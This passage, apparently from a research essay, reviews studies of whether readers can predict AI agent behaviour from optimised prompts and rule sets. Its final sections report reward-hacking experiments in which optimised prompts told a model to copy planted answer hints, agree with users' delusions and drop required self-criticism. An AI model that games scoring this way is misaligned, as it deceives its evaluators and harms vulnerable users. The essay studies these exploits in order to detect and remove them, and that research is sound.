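No row differs by more than four problems, so chance could explain every difference. If Mistral had followed its message literally, it would have answered each problem with one of two words and solved none. Instead, it solved four more than it did without a message. None of the 59 hand-written messages did worse than no message on the same problems, and the average score with them was about 40%. These messages included "This will be fun!" and "You are as smart as ChatGPT." Mistral may do a little better with any system message, in which case the even-or-odd message helped only because it was a system message.

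The experiment didn't include the rewriting tests that could have isolated the effect of the Star Trek theme. A tester could have changed the spaceship to a submarine, replaced the order with a paragraph about gardening, or given the prompt to the other two models. But the tester would first have needed to try enough new problems to check whether there was an effect to explain.

### Unreadable text and fluent text

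Researchers can also find prompts that make no sense to anyone but have much the same effect on a model as an ordinary sentence. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) recorded how a model continued an ordinary prompt, then searched for a different string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that made the same continuations likely. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", they found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop.

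Melamed and colleagues deleted each token in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The final full stop mattered most in both versions of the sentence about Tom, scoring 14.80 in the ordinary version and 16.23 in the unreadable one. The next most influential tokens were "Tom", at 7.65, and "Bee", at 2.75. Few readers would pick the full stop as the most important part of the sentence, but its influence makes sense for a model that has to predict what comes next. These prompts were mostly short texts to continue or single requests, so the result may not apply to rules that an agent consults on every turn.

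A simple classifier could also tell the two kinds of prompt apart from a small number of the models' internal activations. Melamed and colleagues expected the unreadable prompts to depend more on those activations, but setting the activations to zero reduced the performance of both kinds to a similar degree in most layers. Because two prompts can lead to similar output through distinguishable internal states, similar output doesn't show that a model processed them in the same way.

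Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain why such searches produce gibberish and how to avoid it. Their system starts from an answer, a, and looks for a question, q, that leads a model to give it. A search that only minimises −log P(a|q), and so makes the answer as likely as possible, is free to use any string that works. They add a term for how likely the question is as a piece of English:

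−log P(a|q) − log P(q).

The system drafts a question with a second model trained to work backwards from answers. It then proposes small random changes to the wording and accepts or rejects them in a way that favours a low total. Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested it with a one-billion-parameter model on 371 questions. An AI judge chose its question over those from three other methods 329 times. Its questions were also the most fluent, but they made the right answer slightly less likely than the original questions did.

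A question the system recovers may be fluent but differ from the original. One original asked who won the 2018 Formula 1 French Grand Prix. The recovered version asked who the most professional racing driver of the current century is, and the model still answered "Sebastian Vettel". Someone who saw only the recovered question could read it easily but would misunderstand what the original had asked.

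Using a language model to write the mutations in an evolutionary search has much the same effect as the second term, because the model rarely proposes text that would be unlikely in English. Good prose in an evolved constitution is therefore weak evidence that the agents use its meaning.

### Putting a hidden cause into words

Sometimes a text search does recover the real cause of a behaviour. When a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too, although the numbers never mention them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) set out to recover the instruction from the numbers.

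In theory this is possible, because no other prompt predicts the data better on average than the one that produced it. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

1. It keeps the model fixed and learns a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that takes the place of ordinary words and makes the number data as likely as possible.
2. It asks the same model to put this prompt into words.
3. It builds the description sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

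Hu and colleagues ran it five times for each of four animals. It named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs, and an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words managed 17. Seven other prompt optimisers never named it. Some of the results, averaged over the 20 runs, were as follows, with a lower loss meaning a better fit to the numbers:

| Prompt | Loss | How often the model named the animal as its favourite |
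|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 0.410 | 98% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% |
| Found by GBDA, unreadable | 0.452 | 9% |
| The model's default prompt | 0.516 | 5% |
| Found by OPRO, readable | 0.551 | 9% |

On the number data, GBDA closed about 60% of the gap between the default prompt and the original instruction, and SALVE closed about 75%. Although these results are fairly close, only SALVE's prompts made the model prefer the animal. Two rule sets with similar scores in a search could likewise lead to very different behaviour in cases the search didn't test.

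OPRO, which uses a language model to propose prompts, produced a prompt for the cat data that described the model as "a strict numeric puzzle solver". The prompt doesn't mention cats, and on average OPRO's prompts predicted the numbers worse than an empty prompt did. But it is a sensible summary of what the examples look like, and a person who read both would have had no reason to doubt it.

SALVE's descriptions aren't fully reliable either. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues selected training data that would make models flatter their users. One recovered prompt correctly contained an instruction to compliment people, but it also contained strong opinions about carbohydrates, which had nothing to do with how the researchers had selected the data. A reader who didn't already know how the data was selected would have to test each sentence to find out which one was accurate.

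### Predicting what a single edit will do

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, made such tests routine. Their system adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt, such as changing a sheep to a goat, and records whether the target model's output changes in a chosen way. A second model then lists which kinds of edit produce that change and which don't. Kalibhat and colleagues call this list a constitution, but it describes a model's behaviour and no agent has to follow it.

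The list has to earn its place through prediction. A language model reads it together with a proposed edit and forecasts whether the edit will succeed. Its mistakes guide the next revision of the list. On examples with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, where guessing would be right half the time, the final lists gave these results:

| Goal of the edits | Models tested | Accuracy of the forecasts |
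|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer under 50 words | 7 | 87–97% |
| Make a mathematics problem harder to answer correctly | 4 | 67–78% |
| Make an image match its description less well | 3 | 91–92% |

For the first goal, three of the seven models were as accurate with the first draft of the list as with the final one, probably because anyone can guess that asking for a short answer makes answers shorter. The mathematics result is more informative, because accuracy started at 55% to 69% and rose for all four models. The lists also helped to choose edits. With up to four edits per problem, the share of problems GPT-5 got wrong rose from 13% to 62%.

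Adding irrelevant variables to a problem confused GPT-5 but had little effect on two Gemini models and o4-mini.

The method depends on an automatic rater to decide whether each edit succeeded, so if the rater consistently misjudges some kind of edit, the list could be wrong about the model. Kalibhat and colleagues also built the lists from single edits, so the lists could miss two instructions that matter only in combination. Still, the same procedure would suit evolved rule sets. A tester could change one concept in a clause, such as "nearby teammates" to "all teammates", and predict how the agents' actions would change before running them.

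Biddulph and Carroll report a case where readers could predict a model's behaviour from the text of its prompt. Their optimised prompts described in plain language how to exploit flaws in the scoring. When they removed those descriptions before using the prompts, the models behaved better and kept the legitimate gains in performance, so the descriptions had caused the cheating.

### A pointless taboo that helped agents learn a useful one

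A rule can also change behaviour in the way it states, but help for a reason that its wording doesn't suggest. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put neural-network agents with no prior knowledge in a simulated world full of berries, where they learned by trial and error. Each berry earned four points, but a hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous pink one, its later berries earned only one point each. Without any rules, agents never learned to avoid pink berries, because too much happened between eating one and the harm it caused.

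In a second version, an agent that ate a pink berry changed colour to the others. Any agent that then zapped it earned 15 points, and the zapped agent lost 35. An agent that zapped an innocent one lost 20 points. Agents now learned to avoid the poisonous pink berries, since punishment usually came much sooner than the poison's effects. The third version added the same penalty for eating a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a silly rule.

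The silly rule raised the group's total reward in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and divided training into ten periods. Groups with both rules earned more than groups with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The extra rule produced more offences early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Punishing works the same way whatever the offence, so they also became better at enforcing the useful rule, and other agents learned sooner to avoid the poison.

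To check this, Köster and colleagues placed trained agents one at a time in a room with a single object. Agents from populations with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. More early punishment was also correlated with less poisoning later, though within the silly-rule populations the correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

Someone who read the two taboos would probably conclude either that the second berry was harmful or that the rule against it was useless. Deleting the rule after the agents were fully trained might seem to confirm that it was useless, because they would already have had the practice. Deleting it before training would reveal the benefit. Replacing it with a ban on another harmless berry should show that the choice of berry doesn't matter, since the new ban would provide the same practice.

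This mechanism works only in agents that learn. The language models in Kumar and colleagues' grid world keep the same weights throughout, so a pointless rule can't train them over thousands of games, though it could still help agents that carry notes from one run to the next. The berry agents never read a rule, because the simulation conveyed it only through colours and points.

### Whether newer models simply do what the text says

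A reasonable objection is that T0++ and Llama 2 are old and that current models follow written instructions much more literally. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) provides good evidence for this. It asked coding agents to extend a program in which all six existing examples followed one convention, while a written rule required the opposite one. With the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's gpt-6-sol adopted the required convention and produced working code in 59 of 60 trials. Without guidance, they never adopted it. When given an example of the required code instead of the rule, they succeeded in only 38 of 60 trials. In one of the two tasks, Sonnet followed the rule in all 15 trials and the example in none.

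A remark about fish stock could not have produced this result, because the agents needed information about which convention to use. The objection holds for a specific instruction whose outcome is easy to check. Even a small recent model can follow instructions too literally, as when Qwen3-4B followed He's planted rule to write counts as words.

An agent can follow a rule and benefit from it for reasons other than what the rule says. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes an earlier study of coding agents in which randomly sampled rules helped about as much as rules that people had selected. Only explicit prohibitions improved performance on their own. An agent could obey every rule in both sets and still gain mainly from something the sets share, such as a general reminder to be careful. The paper also mentions an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which the length of an instruction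 file, its order and conflicts within it had no significant effect on how well agents followed instructions.

Reading a text literally can also mislead, because the text may be false. Groups in Niranjani and colleagues' study did better in the public goods game when the text described penalties that did not exist.

Evolved rules for groups fall between these cases. "Deposit any resource your team needs at once" is about as specific as a coding convention, and current models probably follow it because of what it means. "Avoid broadcasts unless you find a rich cluster" is more open to interpretation.

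## Whether readers can predict behaviour from the rules

A reader who expects agents to follow the rule "avoid broadcasts unless you find a rich cluster" literally can predict when they will broadcast, and a tester can check the prediction. The same test works for any rule set. Before running the agents, the tester gives the rules to a person or a language model and describes situations that the search did not use. The reader predicts what the agents will do and what will change if a particular clause is removed. The tester then runs the agents with and without the clause and scores the predictions.

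### Scoring the forecasts

Probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no answers, and the Brier score is a common way to score them. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

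The score means little without a baseline, because people can guess a lot from the task itself. Nobody needs the rules to predict that a robot with a nearly flat battery will look for a charger. The tester should therefore put the same questions to people who know the warehouse and the robots but haven't seen the rules. If B is the average score of the readers and B₀ the average score of the others, the benefit of reading the rules is

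1 − B/B₀.

This score is 1 if the readers' forecasts are perfect, 0 if the rules made no difference, and negative if they did worse with the rules than without them.

Suppose the warehouse robots again have three rules: Wait (stay outside an aisle until it is empty), Keep Out (never enter an aisle with another robot in it) and Unload (unload on reaching the shelf). These forecasts are invented:

| Question | Outcome | Forecast with the rules | Forecast without them |
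|---|---|---|---|
| Will a robot enter an aisle that another robot is using? | No | 10% | 30% |
| Will a loaded robot unload as soon as it reaches the shelf? | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| Will a robot enter an aisle that has just emptied? | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| Will deliveries fall if someone deletes Wait? | No | 90% | 50% |
| Will deliveries fall if someone deletes Keep Out? | No | 90% | 50% |
| Will deliveries fall if someone deletes Unload? | Yes | 90% | 50% |

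On the three questions about behaviour, the reader scores 0.01 and the other person 0.113, so the benefit of reading is 1 − 0.01/0.113 = 0.91. On the three questions about deletions, the reader scores (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01)/3 = 0.543 and the other person 0.25, so the benefit is −1.17. The reader knows that each aisle rule prevents collisions and wrongly concludes that the robots need both. Averaging all six questions would hide this difference, so the tester should report the two kinds of forecast separately. A real test would need far more than six questions.

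Language-model agents add a complication because they don't always do the same thing in the same situation. If an agent takes an action with probability p and the reader forecasts q, the expected score on that question is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is noise that no reader can avoid. For an action that the agent takes 70% of the time, the noise is 0.21, which is nearly as bad as the score for answering 50% every time. Running each situation 20 times and comparing q with the share of runs in which the agent takes the action cuts the noise to about 0.01.

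The best test questions are ones that careful and careless readers would answer differently. In Kumar and colleagues' grid world, a tester could ask what an empty-handed agent will do on a tile with two units of wood that its team needs. A reader who remembers the rule about rich clusters will say it broadcasts, while one who applies the priorities will say it gathers. Kumar and colleagues did not ask readers such questions. Kalibhat and colleagues did score forecasts, but a language model made them, and the outside model failed to predict Cortex's verdicts from the text of rules and skills. Evidence about human readers has to come from other fields.

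### Feeling sure and being right

People are poor judges of whether they understand a rule set, though asking them would take much less work than scoring their forecasts. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying to do this. They overrated themselves much less on procedures, such as how to cook a dish.

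A reader may know the instructions in an evolved rule set perfectly well, but the reason they raise the score is harder to see. A reader who is rightly sure of the instructions could easily feel just as sure of the reason without understanding it.

People can even improve a design without learning why it works. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave students in Lille a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students were arranged in chains of five. Each had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds, so the chain worked like a small evolutionary search in which people made the changes.

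Over 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass starts. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels, five for each factor, and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first person in a chain got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so the predictions did not improve even though the wheels did.

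In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one that covered a single factor and 18 received one that covered neither. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Students with a one-factor theory did better on the pairs that tested that factor and worse on the others, and they mostly tried designs that fitted the theory. The reasons attached to evolved rules could affect readers in the same way. Someone who reads that depositing at once "keeps contribution high" already has an explanation, and may not think about how far away the building site is.

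Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and drew a more favourable conclusion about human understanding. Scores on the ten pairs were again unrelated to wheel speed. But the written theories, marked from 0 to 4, improved over the first four people in a chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the pairs were a poor test because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing finished ones. They also describe a version of the experiment in Lyon whose researchers attribute part of the progress to people's reasoning about physical objects.

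So people do seem to learn something they can put into words. It is hard to tell how much, because everyone except the first person in a chain had read the previous person's theory, and some of the better theories may be partly copied. The people who wrote better theories were no better at predicting which wheel would win. Similarly, an auditor who can write a good summary of a rule set may be no better than others at predicting what it will do.

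A method keeps working for people who do not understand it as long as the situation stays the same, but someone who has to adapt it to new materials or a new task will often need to know why it works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about people who prepare manioc, a root crop, by steps they cannot explain.

### Checking rules for robots

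*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gave people a task much closer to auditing an evolved rule set. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times, such as that a robot always stays out of an area between two given moments. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such rules interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

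Sixty-two adults took part, some of them specialists in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such languages. Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case gave a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team, and participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules guarantee a win, that no plan can satisfy the rules, or that the rules allow a plan that loses.

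The average accuracy was 45%. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who always gave that answer without reading them could expect to score 50%. Reading the rules seems to have helped a little compared with guessing at random among the three answers, which would give 33%.

People were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many of them looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader who sees "If battery is below 10%, stop and call for help" and pictures a robot doing so makes a similar mistake, because imagining one run that fits the rule doesn't show what happens in every run.

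Each set of rules appeared as a formula, as English text or as a decision tree. People liked the English best, but they were no more accurate with it. This counts against the idea that plain language makes rules understandable. However, the English was a line-by-line translation of the formula, with indented blocks, and not the kind of prose a language model would write. Longer and more deeply nested rules didn't lead to significantly more mistakes, but even the longest had only 49 symbols.

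People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 people who knew the field well were also very confident, even when they were wrong. Everyone was new to this task, and someone who checked specifications for a living would probably do better. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study, in which people trained in a related logic judged whether a single sequence of events obeyed a formula. Accuracy was higher in that study, but those people also had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with those that obeyed it.

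### Short rules, long rules and unusual cases

People who shorten a rule set to help its readers assume that its length makes it hard to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested this with invented rules about which meals or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one set of experiments, the rules had two, five or ten lines. People had to choose something the rules would recommend, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right.

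Each extra line added about a second to the time people took, but length had no significant effect on accuracy. In a separate experiment, each additional concept that people had to work out before applying the rules added about six seconds. A rule set that defines "red aisle" once and uses the term throughout could therefore be slower to read than a longer one that repeats the definition.

The questions about a changed fact were the hardest. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering them correctly were about a quarter of those for choosing a recommendation in the medical version, and less than a fifth in the meal version. Predicting what will happen when someone deletes a clause also involves a change, and is probably harder, because the reader has to work through a different list instead of applying the same list to a different alien. The participants were also better than average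 readers. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367, and nearly all of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a larger series of four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a weight and adds the results. The formula used either two or eight features, and some people saw its weights while others saw only the final price. For ordinary apartments, every version gave the same price.

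People who saw the two-feature formula with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, so showing how a formula works helps readers only if they can understand it. Even the short formula didn't lead people to rely on its predictions more, although copying those predictions would have improved their estimates.

The last two apartments were unusual. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it prices a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. The people who could see that figure were best placed to notice the mistake, but they corrected it less than those who saw only the price. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

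The other two experiments suggest that the weights took up people's attention. In one, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the formula, and those who then saw the weights were better at correcting the error than similar people had been before. In the other, a line of text pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. An auditor of evolved rules could adopt both measures by writing down what a sensible agent would do in each situation before reading the rules, and starting with the situations that look strange.

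In this research, the people with the two-feature formula could predict its output, but that didn't help them see where the output was wrong.

Readers may also find a rule convincing for reasons unrelated to how well they can use it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes a person makes when applying a rule to new cases, from plausibility, the likelihood that a person will accept the rule. They used pairs of rules that a computer had learned about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. The two rules in each pair applied to about the same number of cases, but one had more conditions. In nearly 3,000 judgements, 390 people showed no general preference for the shorter rule, and in two of the four subjects they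 found the longer one somewhat more plausible.

An extra condition can make a rule more convincing without improving it. A reader with only a general sense that an evolved constitution is well thought out may be responding to clauses that have no effect.

Later research is not much more encouraging. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) tested explanations that show how much each input counted towards a model's decision. When people had to predict the model's output or answer questions about changed inputs, only the top performers did as well as the researchers had expected people to do with the better kinds of explanation. Some people who saw explanations that hardly varied from case to case found strategies that worked without them. A tester who looked only at these people's accuracy would have credited the explanations.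 This is another reason to include people who haven't read the rules in such tests.

Most of these participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars, so engineers who work with a system every day should do better. But the tests were in one way easier than auditing an evolved constitution, because participants did not have to guess whether an agent would follow the text.

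### Prompts that describe an exploit

The best evidence for readability comes from Biddulph and Carroll, who asked whether a reader can find out from an optimised prompt that a model has learned to cheat. They built three sets of tasks with flaws in the scoring:

- The multiple-choice questions were the ones with planted hints to wrong answers. There were six kinds of hint, such as a black square next to an option or a fake piece of grading code.
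- In the conversations, a user asked about a delusional idea, such as being followed by the same black car everywhere. Notes on earlier conversations showed whether the user trusted AI too much. If so, the score rewarded the model for agreeing.
- In the word puzzles, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. The judge of the puzzle read that criticism too, so the model could gain by leaving it out.

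Biddulph and Carroll optimised prompts on these tasks with GEPA. For comparison, they trained the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. This training produces no new instructions for a person to read, but the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning might mention the exploit. For every answer in which a model had cheated, they used a judging model to check whether the prompt or the reasoning stated the exploit.

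Among models that cheated often, the prompts stated the strategy more consistently than the reasoning did in all three sets of tasks. The gap was especially wide in the word puzzles. At similarly high rates of cheating, the judge found the strategy in 93% of cases for prompts whose optimiser was told to look for exploits, and in 1% of cases for the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. The prompts also tended to be explicit. One that Biddulph and Carroll print instructs the model to repeat any earlier answer from the conversation, even a factually wrong one, because this guarantees full marks.

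These results depend on the judging models, so two people each labelled 120 items without seeing the models' verdicts. The items covered both whether a text stated the strategy and whether an answer really cheated. The models agreed with the people 88% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 between the models and the people and 0.85 between the two people.

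Prompts also seem to be easier to judge than reasoning. When Claude Opus 5 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the verdict changed for 4.2% of sampled prompts and 18% of sampled reasoning texts. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that, in the conversation tasks, the new judge would raise the rate from 45% to about 75% for the reasoning of the models that cheated most. The rate for prompts would still be higher, but the size of the gap depends on the reader.

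Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of each prompt that would lead to cheating and keep the legitimate advice. Nobody can edit a model's weights in the same way. In the word puzzles, the edits cut the rate of cheating from 47% to 25% and raised a score for what the designers actually wanted from 0.39 to 0.49. They brought the same kind of improvement in the other two sets of tasks. A person who had read the original prompts could have predicted these improvements, at least in outline.

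The comparison favours prompts, partly because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that a model can carry out without thinking them through, such as copying a letter from a hint. A model trained by reinforcement learning can pick up such a habit without ever mentioning it, while an optimiser that changes only the instructions has to produce the habit through text. For exploits that take planning, such as complicated tricks in programming tasks, the model's reasoning may be just as revealing as the prompt.

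Three of the four versions of the method also instructed the optimiser to look for exploits, and many of the prompts came from those runs. Without those instructions, the results for multiple-choice questions were almost the same. In each of the other two sets of tasks, only one run without them led to cheating more than 60% of the time. In the word puzzles, that run's prompts stated the strategy in 32% of cases, far above 1% but far below 93%. An evolutionary search for good teamwork has no instruction to describe exploits, so 32% is probably the better guide to what its readers could find.

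### Recognising a strategy and knowing the clauses

The judge and the two human readers had instructions that described the exploit, so they only had to recognise it. An ordinary auditor would have no such description. Biddulph and Carroll tested this harder case by giving the model that edited the prompts only a general definition of cheating. The edited prompts worked about as well as before for the multiple-choice questions and the conversations, but in the word puzzles the rate of cheating fell only from 47% to 43%.

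The editor had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", although every puzzle requires the model to criticise its own answer. The editor hadn't seen the puzzles, and without them this clearly worded instruction looks like harmless advice about format. Readers of an evolved constitution likewise need to know the rules of the game as well as the rules for the agents.

A prompt can also describe a strategy that the model doesn't carry out. Of the multiple-choice prompts, 56 led to cheating no more than 20% of the time, and the judge flagged 30 of them for stating the exploit. Most of these told the model to repeat an earlier answer from the conversation, but the user's message told it not to anchor on that answer, and the model didn't consistently obey the prompt. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the conflicting sentence from the user's message for one such prompt, the average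 reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87. Someone who had read only the prompt would have predicted far more cheating than there was.

Readers can also make the opposite error and miss behaviour that no rule describes, because an optimiser doesn't need to add rules for what the model already does. In an earlier version of the word puzzles, with a milder request for criticism, Qwen rarely criticised itself whatever its prompt contained, so the optimised prompts didn't need to tell it to leave criticism out. An auditor could have read those prompts in full, found nothing wrong, and deployed a model that ignored the user's request. Kumar and colleagues' constitution could have similar gaps. If GPT-OSS-120B already behaved badly in some way that scored well, the search would not have needed a rule for it.

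Some prompts encouraged cheating without describing it. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model then copied the answer from the fake grading code more often. Another told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and it began to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Most such instructions were left over after the editor had removed the main description from the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would find these instructions odd and delete them. That seems likely for the jargon, but the phrase about the grading script could easily pass as a clumsy introduction.

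A reader who finds the exploit may still know little about the rest of the prompt. Many of these prompts kept most of their reward after losing more than half of their text, so much of the text around the exploit had little effect. To find the exploit, a reader only has to pick out one strategy with a large effect. To know what effect each clause has, the reader would also have to identify the sentences that do nothing, those that duplicate one another, and those that work only through their tone. The people who labelled the prompts did not have to identify any of these.

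Biddulph and Carroll's experiments provide most of what is needed to test whether readers can predict behaviour from the rules. To shorten the prompts, they scored up to 100 reduced versions of each one, so the results of many deletions are known. A tester could show people the full prompt, ask them to forecast how much each deletion would reduce the reward, and compare their answers with those of people who saw only the length of the deleted text. Before forecasting, the first group could say what strategy the prompt describes, without a hint about what to look for. Some of them would probably find the exploit and still do no better than the others at predicting the effects of the deletions.
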